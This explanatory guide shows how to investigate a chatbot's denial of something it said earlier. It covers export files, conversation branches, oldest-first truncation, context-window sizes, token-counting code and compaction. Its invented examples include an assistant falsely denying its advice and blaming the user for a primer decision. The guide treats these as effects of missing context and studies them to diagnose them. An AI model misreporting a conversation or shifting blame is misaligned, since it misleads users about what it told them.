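A marker showing where truncation happened would fill much of this gap, but the exports don't appear to include one. The Claude export has a `cut_off` flag, but it belongs to thinking blocks, so it most likely marks incomplete reasoning text rather than missing messages. The Claude export also has a `token_budget` block type, in which Portable AI Memory found no useful data. The descriptions of the ChatGPT and Gemini files list no comparable fields.

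Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, does keep such a record, but in session files on the user's own computer rather than in the account export. According to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, these files show where a new segment begins after compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a shorter summary. A programmer who thinks Claude Code has denied an earlier statement can therefore check whether compaction came between the statement and the denial.

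Users of the ordinary chat apps can search a new export for words such as "truncated", "compaction" and "summary", in case a company has added a marker since developers last described the format. Even if the search finds nothing, the model may not have received the whole conversation.

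## Edited, regenerated and removed messages

When the disputed statement and the assistant's denial are on different branches, an export can contain the statement, word for word and correctly labeled, even though it was never part of the conversation in which the assistant denied it.

### How a conversation splits

When a user rewords a question that has already been answered, many chat applications keep the old question and everything after it, and start a new branch from the same point. Optimizely's *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat*, the documentation for a business assistant, describes this arrangement, in which the user moves between versions with arrows beside a counter such as "1 of 2". Regenerating a reply also creates a branch, but one message later, so the same question has two answers and the user can continue from either.

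The stored conversation is therefore a tree. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), which describes a dataset of conversations written mostly by human contributors, defines each message as a node and the first prompt as the root. The path from the root to any node is a valid conversation by itself. The paper calls this path a thread, but chatbot users more often call it a branch.

When the user sends a new message, the application normally collects the messages on the path leading to it and ignores the other branches. If it sent every branch, the model would receive two answers to the same question, or an answer to a question that the user had since reworded. Scholarly's *Retrying with a Different Model*, a help page for another chat product, states that the AI uses the selected version of a reply as context for follow-ups. Artificial Ideas, a website about using chatbots, describes Claude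 the same way, but it relies on a blogger's description.

The evidence for ChatGPT is less direct. A user's post in *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses* links to a section on editing and retrying in an OpenAI help article. The article has since become *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and the section was gone by late November 2026. But ChatGPT's export links every message to a single parent, which is consistent with each reply continuing one path. It would also be odd for ChatGPT to work differently from the other products.

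The user has read both branches and may correctly remember a reply from the abandoned one, but the model answering on the other branch has normally received none of it. The main exception is memory features, which can carry a detail from one branch to another.

ChatGPT also lets users split a conversation into two chats. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025), "Branch in new chat" copies the history up to a chosen message and leaves the original chat intact. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match* adds that the new chat's title starts with "Branch" and that ChatGPT lists it separately. If the assistant made the disputed statement in the original chat after the last copied message, the new chat won't contain it.

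### When the other branch is out of reach

The arrows used to be the easy way to check for another version, but in 2026 many ChatGPT users reported that the arrows had disappeared. In *Urgent regression* (2026), a forum thread from August, the first user describes arrows that returned after an edit and then vanished when the page reloaded. Another user was working on an alternative version of a reply when the chat "reverted back to a different thread", with no way to leave it. Someone in that position could easily send the next message on the wrong branch, mention something from the right one, and have the chatbot deny it because it wasn't in its context.

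Users disagree about whether this was a bug or a redesign. *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT* describes a new version history that opens other versions only as new chats. *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)* quotes a support reply saying that "Try again" replaces the previous response instead of keeping several visible. But another user in the same thread inspected the data that ChatGPT sent to the browser and found all the branches still there, so OpenAI can apparently keep a reply that no longer appears on the screen.

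In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, wthrhonda211 describes being unable to load older messages in the mobile app, finding them on the website, and then editing an early prompt in the app. The chat jumped back to that prompt, and about 300 later messages disappeared from view. They still came up in a search of the chat history, but clicking a result opened the shortened chat. Memories that mentioned the missing messages also remained.

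wthrhonda211 inferred that the original branch still existed and that the app was showing only the edited one. A reply signed "Mark G.", whose role the thread doesn't give, offered the same explanation and recommended looking for a "2/2" control near the message. The thread doesn't record whether that worked for wthrhonda211, so the explanation remains an inference, but it's a plausible one. It accounts for the search results, which deleted messages probably wouldn't produce.

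Another user in the thread had the same problem and at first thought the export showed only the final version of the chat. According to a later post, `conversations.json` appeared to include the full history, with its branches and the missing parts. This user also observed that a third branch seemed to respond to the content of the second, which is harder to explain. If that's right, either text crossed between branches, perhaps through memory, or the app displayed the branches incorrectly. The user didn't post the messages, so there is no way to tell.

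Searching can also miss messages. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the website has loaded long chats in sections, so a browser's "find" command may miss parts that haven't loaded yet. Chats the user has locked don't appear in the history search, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

### Walking from the denial to the root

The ChatGPT export lets an investigator check the branch without relying on the arrows. Each conversation record has a section called `mapping`, which lists the nodes of the tree with their identifiers. The check goes as follows:

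1. Search every conversation file for a few distinctive words from the disputed statement. A short run of words without apostrophes or quotation marks works best, because the file may store punctuation as codes. Write down the identifiers of the message and its conversation.
2. Find the denial in the same way. If it belongs to a different conversation record, the two messages are in separate chats, and the rest of this check doesn't apply.
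3. Starting from the denial, read the `parent` field and go to the node it names. Write down that node's identifier, and repeat until a node has no parent. That node is the root.
4. See whether the disputed statement is on the list.

In a long chat, a few lines of Python can do the third step, once the program has loaded the record as `conversation`:

```python
node = "identifier of the denial"
while node:
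    print(node)
    node = conversation["mapping"][node]["parent"]
```

If the statement is on the list, it came before the denial on the same branch, although the application may still have truncated it. If it isn't, the model probably didn't receive the original words as part of the conversation. If a parent's identifier doesn't match any node, the record is incomplete and the check is inconclusive.

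In this invented tree of eight messages, someone asks about freezing a lasagne, asks for a second answer, argues about it, and later goes back to the first answer.

| Message | Author | Content | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Asks how long a lasagne keeps in the freezer | Root |
| 2 | Assistant | Answers six months | 1 |
| 3 | Assistant | Answers three months, after the user asks for a new reply | 1 |
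| 4 | User | Complains that the assistant said six months before | 3 |
| 5 | Assistant | Replies that it never said six months | 4 |
| 6 | Assistant | Apologizes for having said six months, after the user regenerates message 5 | 4 |
| 7 | User | Returns to message 2 and asks whether a glass dish is safe | 2 |
| 8 | Assistant | Answers that it is, if the glass is made for freezing | 7 |

The disputed statement of six months is message 2, and the denial is message 5. The path up from the denial runs through messages 4, 3 and 1 to the root, an empty node that ChatGPT places above the first message. Message 2 isn't on that path, so the model wrote the denial after receiving a question (message 1), an answer of three months (message 3) and a complaint (message 4). The user is right that the assistant said six months, but the model had no copy of that message when it wrote the denial.

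The chatbot generated the apology in message 6 from the same earlier messages as the denial, so the apology is no better as evidence, even though it happens to be correct.

The tree also shows where the conversation split. Message 1 has two assistant replies as children, which indicates regeneration. Two user messages with the same parent would indicate an edit. Real trees also include hidden messages and tool results as nodes, and several of these may sit on the path between one visible message and the next.

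### Why the current node can mislead

The natural place to start the walk seems to be the `current_node` field, which points to the end of the current path. The conversion program documented in *ChatGPT Export Format* starts there and works back to the root to rebuild the chat.

But there is only one such pointer, and it may not lead to the branch with the denial. In the lasagne tree, it would most likely point to message 8, the latest reply on the branch the user last had open. Walking up from there gives 8, 7, 2, 1 and the root. This path includes the answer of six months but not the denial. An investigator who printed this path and then found the denial by searching the file could wrongly conclude that message 2 was in the model's context when it wrote message 5.

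Sorting all the messages by time is just as misleading, because it produces a single list in which the assistant says six months, then three, then denies having said six. The list looks like one conversation, but the assistant generated none of the replies in the tree from that sequence.

Several common tools start from the current node, including all the scripts that users posted in the forum thread where Marty discussed the export format. Those scripts also skip most system messages and anything that isn't plain text. HCODX's *ChatGPT Exporter* warns that it prints only the active branch, while the raw file holds every branch the user explored. These tools are fine for reading old chats. To investigate a denial with one of the scripts, a user can replace the current node's identifier with the denial's.

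The HTML file that came with older exports may have the same limitation. In *Urgent regression*, a user couldn't see the missing versions in that file but recovered everything by uploading the JSON files to a chatbot. Someone who can't find a statement in the HTML file should search the JSON files before concluding the assistant never wrote it.

### Whether a shared link shows every branch

A shared link probably shows one branch of the conversation, though the evidence is indirect. *Extract prompts/responses from ChatGPT shared conversation pages*, a script by drakedevel (2024), reads the messages from a list named `linear_conversation` in the page's data. The name suggests that, at least in April 2024, OpenAI reduced the conversation tree to a single path before publishing it. The records Yan and colleagues collected also hold one ordered sequence of turns per conversation, but their program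 could have missed other versions on the pages.

OpenAI's current page on sharing doesn't cover branches, including whether recipients can see other versions of a message or which version the link includes. It is presumably the version on the screen when the user creates the link, which the user can check in the preview.

If the user can still switch versions, they can share a link to the branch with the statement, save a copy of that page, and then do the same for the branch with the denial. It's safer to save the first copy before making the second link, since updating a link might change the page it opens. The two copies together can show that the assistant wrote both messages, though neither copy alone would show that the user had changed branches in between.

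### Replies that disappear or stop partway

An export records branches, but it may not include text that appeared on the screen for a few seconds. Companies document little about what happens to that text.

The least documented case is a reply that a safety filter withdraws after the user has started reading it. OpenAI mentions real-time checks on GPT-5.6 in its help article on GPT-6, and says elsewhere that extra monitoring of GPT-6 Astra may pause or stop a conversation if an agent seems to have misread its instructions. OpenAI doesn't say on either page whether text already on the screen stays there, or whether the application includes it in later contexts. The application might delete the text, replace it with a notice, or hide it from the user while still sending it to the model. Only in the last case would the model have the words it later denied, so a withdrawn reply can't support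 the strong charge until someone establishes which happened.

It's also unclear whether the unfinished text of a reply becomes part of the next context when the user stops it midway. The Opal documentation explains how to stop a reply but doesn't address this. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes a ChatGPT feature from November 2025 that lets users add information to a long-running query without losing progress. The model must keep something from before the interruption, but the article doesn't say whether that includes half-written sentences.

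Partial replies may have become more common in October 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-6 that can begin answering while it is still thinking. The user can read an early conclusion and press stop before the model adds to it. A shared link may not show a reply until it is complete.

When a user interrupts a voice reply, the words they heard can differ from the words the model generated. If the application generates speech faster than it plays it, the model may have produced a whole sentence by the time the user cuts in halfway through. The next context could then contain the whole sentence, only the part the user heard, or neither. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* (2026) release notes say that ChatGPT Voice supports interruption but don't specify which text it keeps afterward. A written transcript doesn't settle this, since it could include words the user never heard or leave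 out words they did hear.

Users can test whether a stopped reply stays in the context by asking the assistant for twenty random words, stopping it after about ten, and then asking for the fifth. If it gives the right word, the unfinished reply was almost certainly in the context, because the model would be very unlikely to guess it. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the reply was missing, since models also make mistakes with text in their context. An ordinary temporary chat is a good place for the test because, according to OpenAI, these chats don't use memory by default. The result applies only to that product and that way of stopping a reply, and an update could change it.

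## Estimating whether the earlier message was still in the window

Even if the disputed statement is on the same branch as the denial, the application may have truncated that branch before the model replied, and the exports have no known marker for this. But applications truncate conversations because of their length, so a user can measure how much text came between the statement and the denial. If there was little, the model very likely had the statement, and if there was more than the whole context window can hold, the original message can't have been in the context. For amounts in between, counting doesn't give an answer.

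### Window sizes in 2026

The size of the window depends on the product, the plan and often the model. *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, a guide by AI Toolbox, has a full list for ChatGPT. AI Toolbox, which sells a browser extension for chatbots, took the figures from OpenAI's plan table on September 9, 2026. The list separates instant models, which answer right away, from reasoning models, which think at length first. The Claude figures below come from Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and the Gemini figures come from a Google help page.

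| Product and plan | Mode or model | Window in tokens | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | Instant | 27,000 | September 2026 |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus, Business | Instant | 54,000 | September 2026 |
| ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise | Instant | 128,000 | September 2026 |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus, Business, Enterprise | Reasoning | 256,000 | September 2026 |
| ChatGPT Pro | Reasoning | 400,000 | September 2026 |
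| Claude, paid plans | Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | November 2026 |
| Claude, paid plans | Fable 5, Opus 4.6 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 | 500,000 | November 2026 |
| Claude, paid plans | Other models | 200,000 | November 2026 |
| Gemini without a plan | All | 32,000 | May 2026 |
| Gemini, AI Plus | All | 128,000 | May 2026 |
| Gemini, AI Pro and Ultra | All except Deep Think | 1,000,000 | May 2026 |
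| Gemini, AI Ultra | Deep Think | 192,000 | May 2026 |

OpenAI's pages support most of the ChatGPT rows. *Pricing* already listed 27,000 tokens for Free accounts in June 2026. *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from the same month, listed 128,000 for instant answers on Pro and Enterprise, 256,000 for reasoning on paid plans and 400,000 for reasoning on Pro. The 54,000 for Plus relies on AI Toolbox's reading of the plan table, which seems likely to be correct because its figure for Free matches OpenAI's.

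That help page also listed 16,000 tokens for instant answers on Free and 32,000 on Plus and Business, so two OpenAI pages disagreed in June. The help page was probably out of date, because Willison found 16,000, 32,000 and 128,000 in the plan table when GPT-5.2 was current. OpenAI may also have changed what it counts, because the newer table calls its figure the "total context window". An older version of OpenAI's *Pricing*, from the GPT-4 period, listed 8,000 for Free and 32,000 for Plus. By late November 2026, OpenAI no longer gave window sizes in its help article on GPT-6.

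These changes can reverse the result of an investigation. If a Plus user's conversation has run for 40,000 tokens since the disputed statement, the statement can't have survived in a window of 32,000 tokens, but it may have in one of 54,000. The investigator therefore needs the limit that applied on the day of the chat. The Internet Archive has old copies of the plan table, and Willison used one to show that the plans already had different limits in September 2025.

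The API's context windows are often much larger than the app's and don't apply to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Chat Latest* listed 400,000 tokens for the instant model that ChatGPT uses. Willison, who has written about these products for years, admits he had assumed the API figure for GPT-5.2 also applied to ChatGPT.

Claude's window can also depend on the app. Opus 4.6 has a window of 500,000 tokens in ordinary chat, 1 million in Claude Code and 200,000 in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. The free plan has no fixed figure because its window can vary with demand, according to Anthropic's *How large is Claude’s context window?*.

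Gemini's limits seem to have stayed the same since May. A separate guide by AI Toolbox (2026) gave the same figures for all three plan levels in November, and Google's *Get more out of Gemini* still advertised 1 million tokens with AI Pro that month. Google says work and school accounts get either 32,000 or 1 million tokens, depending on the plan.

Gemini users have questioned whether chats get the full advertised window. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, from June 2026, quotes one who estimated that a chat keeps only about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages, even though Gemini can take in a huge file at the start. Others reported that AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, did provide the full window. Android Authority asked Google about the discrepancy but had no answer by publication. The complaints are weak evidence of truncation,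 since a model can also overlook text that is still in its context. Still, it's safer to treat the published window as the most a chat could have held.

Some context windows are so large that truncation is a poor explanation for a denial. By OpenAI's usual estimate, 27,000 tokens is about 20,000 words, which a busy conversation can reach in a day or two. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or several long novels. If someone using Claude Opus 5.5 on a paid plan gets a denial after an hour of typing, truncation almost certainly didn't cause it, unless files or tools added a lot of text.

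### What happens at the limit

When a conversation no longer fits in the context window, the application has to drop part of it, shorten it or stop. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can work on a "first in, first out" basis, so the oldest messages leave the context first. Anthropic's API instead rejects any request whose input is larger than the window, with the error "prompt is too long".

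According to AI Toolbox, ChatGPT usually stops sending the earliest messages to the model without telling the user. Sometimes it instead displays "You've reached the maximum length for this conversation," and the user can read the chat but not add to it. Google warns only that Gemini's replies may not take all the content into account once it exceeds the context window. On paid plans with code execution turned on, Claude summarizes earlier messages as the conversation nears the limit, so it may keep their meaning but not their exact wording.

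Anthropic's API refuses input that is too long instead of dropping part of it. If a program built on the API sent the full history and hadn't turned on any feature that removes or summarizes parts of it, then a reply from Claude proves that the whole input fit. Even a reply denying the earlier statement is therefore evidence that the model had it. A denial in a chat app isn't evidence of this, because the app may have left out the statement to make the conversation fit.

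### The test for oldest-first truncation

Four quantities determine whether a statement survives oldest-first truncation:

- **W** is the context window that applied to the denial.
- **T** is the number of tokens from the disputed statement through the latest message, which is the user's message that led to the denial.
- **F** is the fixed overhead, meaning the tokens that the application sends every time, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions, custom instructions and memories.
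- **R** is the space that the application reserves for the output, including any reasoning.

OpenAI and Anthropic both confirm that F and R exist but don't say how large they are. OpenAI says that system instructions, memories and internal processing take up part of ChatGPT's window. Anthropic always reserves part of Claude's window for the response and warns that tools and connectors use many tokens.

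Suppose the application drops the oldest message, checks whether the rest fits, and repeats until it does. By the time it reaches the disputed statement, it has dropped everything earlier, and the remaining conversation is T tokens long. If T fits in the window alongside F and R, the application stops there and the statement survives. If it doesn't fit, the statement is the next message to go. The statement therefore survives if

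T + F + R ≤ W

This formula doesn't include messages from before the statement. Even when a chat is ten times longer than the window, the window may still contain everything said in the last half hour. The length of the whole chat, which people usually look at, matters only if the statement came near the beginning.

Since F and R are unknown, an investigator can only try a range for each. For an instant model on ChatGPT Plus, an investigator can take W as 54,000 and assume that F is between 3,000 and 10,000 and R is between 2,000 and 8,000. F and R together then take between 5,000 and 18,000 tokens, which leaves between 36,000 and 49,000 for the conversation. Under these assumptions, a statement is present if T is at most 36,000 and absent if T is more than 49,000.

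| T | T + F + R with the smallest values | T + F + R with the largest values | Was the statement in the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 30,000 | 43,000 | Present, since both totals fit in 54,000 |
| 38,000 | 43,000 | 56,000 | Undetermined, since only the smaller total fits |
| 60,000 | 65,000 | 78,000 | Absent, since neither total fits |

With the 32,000-token window from the June help page, the 25,000-token case becomes undetermined and the 38,000-token case becomes absent.

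In the 60,000-token case, T alone is larger than the window, so F and R don't affect the result. They do affect the 25,000-token result, and there is some reason to think that the assumed values are too low. AI Toolbox copied OpenAI's estimates that a user can put about 320 pages into the 256,000-token reasoning window and 680 pages into the 400,000-token one. OpenAI set aside 128,000 tokens of each window for output, which left 128,000 and 272,000 tokens for input. Dividing those input limits by the page estimates gives exactly 400 tokens per page for both windows.

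At that rate, OpenAI's estimate of 40 pages for the 54,000-token window comes to 16,000 tokens, which leaves 38,000 for everything else. If a conversation gets only 16,000 tokens, the 25,000-token case changes from present to absent. OpenAI could instead be estimating the longest single message, or using a different number of tokens per page for instant models. It calls the figures approximate and says they can change with the features in use. A cautious investigator would treat 16,000 tokens as the safe limit for Plus and describe anything between 16,000 and 36,000 as "present if the overhead is small".

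The division into input and output also matters for reasoning models. Up to 128,000 of the 256,000 tokens are for output, so it would be a mistake to compare T with the full 256,000. With F between 3,000 and 10,000, that leaves between 118,000 and 125,000 tokens for the conversation. All three cases in the table would fit comfortably.

The test assumes that the application sends as much of the conversation as will fit. The painter's chatbot sent only the latest three turns, so a conversation of five short turns would pass the test even though the earliest turns were not sent. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as favoring relevant material as well as recent material, in which case an old message could stay in the context while a newer one is dropped. If T is larger than W, the complete conversation can't have been in the window, but an old message that the application selected as relevant could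 have been.

### Counting the tokens

The count should cover only the branch that leads to the denial, from the disputed statement through the user's message just before the denial. The denial itself is output, so it belongs to R.

For English prose, dividing the word count by 0.75 often gives a good enough estimate of the token count. In the Plus example, the boundaries of 36,000 and 49,000 tokens are about 27,000 and 37,000 words. If the text since the statement is 8,000 words long, it is far below both, so a more exact count would add little.

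For a ChatGPT export, this program follows the same `parent` fields as before and totals the tokens with tiktoken. It assumes the conversation record is already loaded.

```python
import tiktoken

encoding = tiktoken.get_encoding("o200k_base")
nodes = conversation["mapping"]
node = nodes["identifier of the denial"]["parent"]
total = 0
while node:
    message = nodes[node].get("message")
    if message:
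        content = message["content"]
        for part in content.get("parts") or [content.get("text")]:
            if isinstance(part, str):
                total += len(encoding.encode(part, disallowed_special=()))
    if node == "identifier of the disputed statement":
        break
    node = nodes[node].get("parent")
print(total)
```

The total includes hidden messages and much of the tool output, but not images, reasoning, or the labels that mark who wrote each message. The labels add only a few tokens each. If the application drops whole turns rather than single messages, the user's question before the statement has to fit too, so it's worth adding that question to the count when the total is close to the window's limit.

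Developers who use Claude through the API can estimate the size of a request in advance with a service from Anthropic, and every response includes the number of tokens the request actually used. ChatGPT's own app doesn't show a token count on any plan, according to AI Toolbox. AI Toolbox's extension adds a meter, but the company describes the count as an approximation that can't include the system prompt or hidden tool output.

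### What makes the count wrong

Using the wrong tokenizer is usually a small problem. In the Plus example, a count of 25,000 would have to be 11,000 tokens too low before the result changed. But if the count were 38,000, an overcount of only 2,000 would be enough to change the result from "undetermined" to "present". Estimates based on words tend to be too low for code, heavily punctuated text and languages other than English, which makes the earlier message seem more likely to have been in the window than it was.

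Text that the user never saw can cause much larger errors. If ChatGPT searched the web after making the disputed statement, the results may have taken up thousands of tokens, even though the screen shows only a short answer with links. A count based on a shared link or a copy of the screen will miss most of these tokens. A count based on the export may include too many, because an application can stop sending old tool results to the model once they are no longer needed. Anthropic offers developers a feature that does this. It makes sense to run the test twice, first with only the visible messages and then with the tool output added. If both totals give the same answer, the user doesn't need to know which is more accurate.

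Images take up space in the context window but don't show up in a word count. A conversation with thirty photographs of a damp wall may contain only a few hundred words and still be long in tokens.

Files can be larger still. AI Toolbox estimates that a 60-page PDF has about 30,000 words, or 40,000 tokens. If a Plus user uploaded one after the disputed statement and the application sent all of it, the 25,000-token case would grow to 65,000 tokens and the result would change from present to absent. If the application sent only a few passages, the result might not change. A file uploaded before the statement would leave the context first, unless the application sends it again with every message, in which case its tokens belong in F.

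Some models also keep the reasoning from earlier turns, which takes up space without appearing in the visible conversation.

### When the model changes partway through

The relevant context window is the one in effect when the chatbot made the denial, which may differ from the one in effect when the chat began. In June 2026, ChatGPT could switch automatically from Instant to Thinking when a request looked complex. It also moved Plus and Go users to a smaller model after 160 messages in three hours, according to OpenAI. The rules have changed since then, but ChatGPT still switches models. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may continue with another available model after a user reaches a limit on thinking. On the $200 Pro plan, it switches automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking when a user runs out of the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro.

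This could produce a very suspicious-looking conversation. Suppose a Plus user and a reasoning model have exchanged 70,000 tokens since the disputed statement, which is still in the context. The user then reaches a limit, ChatGPT continues with an instant model, and the conversation no longer fits in the 54,000-token window. When the user asks about the statement, the assistant denies it. The next morning the user goes back to the reasoning model, the application sends the longer history again, and the assistant quotes the statement word for word. The instant model didn't have the statement in its context when it issued the denial, but the user could understandably conclude that the chatbot had known all along.

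An investigator with a ChatGPT export should compare the `model_slug` of the denial with those of the messages around it. The mode shown on the screen is less reliable because ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while Instant remains selected, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI specified that the larger reasoning windows applied only if the user selected Thinking manually. If that rule still applies, a reply can include reasoning but have only the smaller window. If it's unclear which window applied, the investigator can run the test with both.

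Switching models in Claude can also change the window. For a paid user in ordinary chat, switching from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 reduces it from 1 million tokens to 500,000. Gemini users who reach their limit for the Thinking or Pro model can continue the same chat with Fast, but this may not change the window, since Google sets it by plan for all three. However, if a user's AI Pro subscription ended between the statement and the denial, their window would have shrunk from 1 million tokens to 32,000.

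### Early details that reappear

The assistant's replies can show what was in its context. Suppose a different painter mentions in the first turn that the bathroom is on a houseboat, and nobody repeats it. Much later, the assistant denies having advised against a primer and adds that damp is always worse on a houseboat. The model is very unlikely to have guessed this, so the first turn, or some record of it, was probably in the context. If the application drops the oldest messages first, everything after that turn was there too, including the advice about primer. Truncation would then be an unlikely explanation for the denial.

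If the chatbot recalls a detail from before the disputed statement, that suggests the statement was in the context too, while recalling a detail from after it suggests very little. The detail should also be hard to guess. A chatbot could guess that a conversation about painting involved ladders, so recalling them proves nothing, but recalling an unusual name or an exact measurement might be evidence.

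An early detail can reappear even if the original message is no longer in the window. The user or the assistant may have repeated it later, a summary may have included it, or the application may have saved it as a memory. Searching the branch for the detail can show whether it was repeated. Summaries and memories are harder to rule out, although a user can look through the saved memories and check whether the memory feature was on.

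If an earlier reply reused an old detail, the distance back to that detail also gives a minimum for how much conversation fit at that point. Suppose that halfway through a chat the assistant mentions a detail from 45,000 tokens earlier, and the investigator finds no other place it could have come from. The window, minus the overhead and the space for output, must have been at least 45,000 tokens. If the same model with the same settings later denied a statement from 38,000 tokens back, the statement was probably in the context. This would settle the undetermined case in the table without guessing F or R. It also works for Gemini, whatever the true size of its chat window.

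Users can measure how far back the context reaches in a new chat with the same model and settings, and with memory off. They put a different invented word at the top of each of twenty or thirty long messages, then ask once for every invented word the assistant can find. The oldest word it gets right shows roughly how far back the context reached. Spreading the text over many messages is better than pasting it all at once, given the complaint that Gemini handles one huge file better than a long chat. The result applies to the product on the day of the test, so it is most useful soon after the denial.

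If the assistant doesn't mention an early detail, that is much weaker evidence, because usually there was no reason to mention it. Even an ignored instruction may still have been in the context, since models get worse at finding and using information as the context grows. Anthropic calls this problem "context rot".

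## Summaries and memories that replace the original words

Compaction replaces older messages with a short summary, so the model often doesn't receive the words that the user remembers. Memory features can have a similar effect across separate chats. A token count doesn't account for compaction, because it treats an old message as either sent or left out.

### How compaction works

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the process for developers who used Claude through the API in May 2026. Once a developer turns the feature on, it works like this:

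1. The API checks whether the input has passed a trigger. The default is 150,000 tokens, and the developer can set it as low as 50,000.
2. If it has, Claude writes a summary of the conversation.
3. The API places the summary in a labeled block, and Claude continues its reply from there.
4. On later requests, the API drops the messages before the block, so Claude receives the summary and whatever came after it.

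The summary replaces all earlier messages unless the developer pauses the process and puts recent ones back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, from November 2026, recommends a newer version in which the application itself requests the summary and can keep the last few turns word for word, summarizing only the older ones.

With the trigger version, the developer's program can keep sending the whole conversation because Anthropic's server removes the summarized part. A log of what the program sent may contain the disputed statement even though the model didn't receive it when writing the denial. Anyone reading the log can check for this by looking for a compaction block between the statement and the denial.

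The default instructions are for Claude to write down anything helpful for continuing the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." They don't require exact wording or a record of who said what. Developers can replace them with their own. Anthropic's *Context editing* documents another version, which runs in the developer's program and requires a record of any promises made to the user. In Anthropic's example of that version, a history of almost 100,000 tokens shrinks to between 2,000 and 3,000.

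OpenAI's API also compacts a conversation when it passes a threshold that the developer sets. The next request contains a compaction item and sometimes other items kept from the earlier context. OpenAI encrypts the compaction item and describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so even the developer can't check whether the disputed statement survived. Developers can read Claude's summaries, however, and the sample code in AWS's *Compaction* prints the start of one.

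Anthropic also lets developers clear old tool results, such as the text of web pages, without summarizing them. By default, clearing starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens, and it spares the three most recent tool uses. Anthropic replaces each cleared result with a note that it was removed, which most truncated conversations lack. Claude's own messages stay. If Claude read a paint maker's data sheet and advised waiting four hours between coats, clearing the sheet might explain a later mistake about what it said, but not a denial that Claude gave the advice. The API includes the number of cleared tool uses in each response, so the developer can check.

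### Which chat apps compact conversations

The Claude app summarizes earlier parts of a conversation on paid plans with code execution turned on. Anthropic says that users may see Claude "organizing its thoughts" while it does this. The notice shows that Claude is managing the context, but not what the summary left out. Anthropic also says that it preserves the full chat history so that Claude can refer to it later, but doesn't explain how. If Claude denies that something was said before the summary, it may therefore have been able to find the words and not looked.

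It's unclear whether ordinary ChatGPT conversations are compacted, since OpenAI's instructions are for developers. In the forum post *Feature request*, a user asks OpenAI for a way to compact a long chat into a new thread, which suggests ChatGPT had no obvious control for this. Google warns that Gemini may not take all of a long chat into account, which could mean either truncation or compaction. For both products, an investigator should record compaction as unknown.

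Some smaller products are more open about summarizing conversations. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* explains how users of the university's chat service can turn compaction on, choose when it starts, and view and edit the summary. GitHub warns users of Copilot CLI, a programming assistant, that its summary may omit exact wording and minor decisions from early in a long conversation.

### How a summary produces a false denial

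In a much longer version of the bathroom chat, the assistant might have written: "New plaster doesn't need a separate primer if it has dried for four weeks and you thin the first coat with 10 percent water." After compaction, the context contains only this:

> The user is painting a newly plastered bathroom with washable matt. The conversation covered thinning the first coat. The user is skipping primer. The next step is the second coat.

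The painter then brings up the earlier advice.

| The painter's complaint | What the summary has on it | A reply the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| "You told me to use 10 percent water." | Thinning, but no number | "We discussed thinning the first coat, but I never gave a percentage." |
| "You said four weeks of drying was enough." | New plaster, but no drying time | "I didn't say how long new plaster should dry." |
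| "You told me to skip the primer." | The painter's choice, but not the advice behind it | "Skipping the primer was your decision. I didn't recommend it." |

All three replies misreport the conversation, but they discuss the subject correctly, so the painter has good reason to think the assistant can see the earlier advice. The primer reply is the nastiest because it shifts the blame to the painter. It could easily come from a summary that recorded a decision but not who suggested it.

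A summary that leaves out a qualification can lead the model to make a false admission instead of a false denial. If the summary had said "Assistant advised that new plaster needs no primer", the model might confirm to the painter that it gave that advice without conditions.

### Beyond present or absent

With compaction, an investigator has to compare the denial with what the summary recorded:

| What the context contained | What a denial would show |
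|---|---|
| The original words | It contradicts the context, if it denies those words |
| A summary recording that the assistant gave the advice | A denial of the advice contradicts the context, but a denial of the exact wording may not |
| A summary that mentions only the subject | It doesn't contradict the context, though a flat "never" goes beyond the evidence |
| No trace of the subject | The same as for the painter's missing turn |

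If the summary is unavailable, the fair conclusion is often that the original words were absent from the chatbot's context and that it is unknown whether the summary kept their substance. An investigator who gave a firm yes or no would be clearing or blaming the model on evidence nobody has seen.

Compaction can also make the token test for oldest-first truncation give the wrong answer. Suppose a Claude conversation on the API, with the default trigger of 150,000 tokens, has reached 149,000 when the assistant makes the disputed statement. The user's next question pushes it past the trigger, and the API summarizes everything. One turn later, the user mentions the statement and the assistant denies making it. Only a few thousand tokens separate the statement from the denial, and the model's window may hold a million, so the test would wrongly indicate that the statement is still in context,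 even though the summary has replaced its wording.

If the whole conversation, measured from its start or the last compaction, never came close to the length that triggers compaction, then compaction didn't remove the statement. The Claude app summarizes a chat only when it approaches the context window limit, so compaction is very unlikely to explain a missing statement in a short chat on a current model.

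### Measured losses

OpenAI has tested how well ChatGPT's memory carries facts between chats, a problem related to compaction but distinct from it. OpenAI compared the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions using prompts that depend on something the user said before. In one example, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". To score well, the reply must correctly use the camera equipment mentioned in an earlier chat. Other tests covered whether ChatGPT followed the user's preferences and whether it allowed for the passage of time.

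Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these results:

| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
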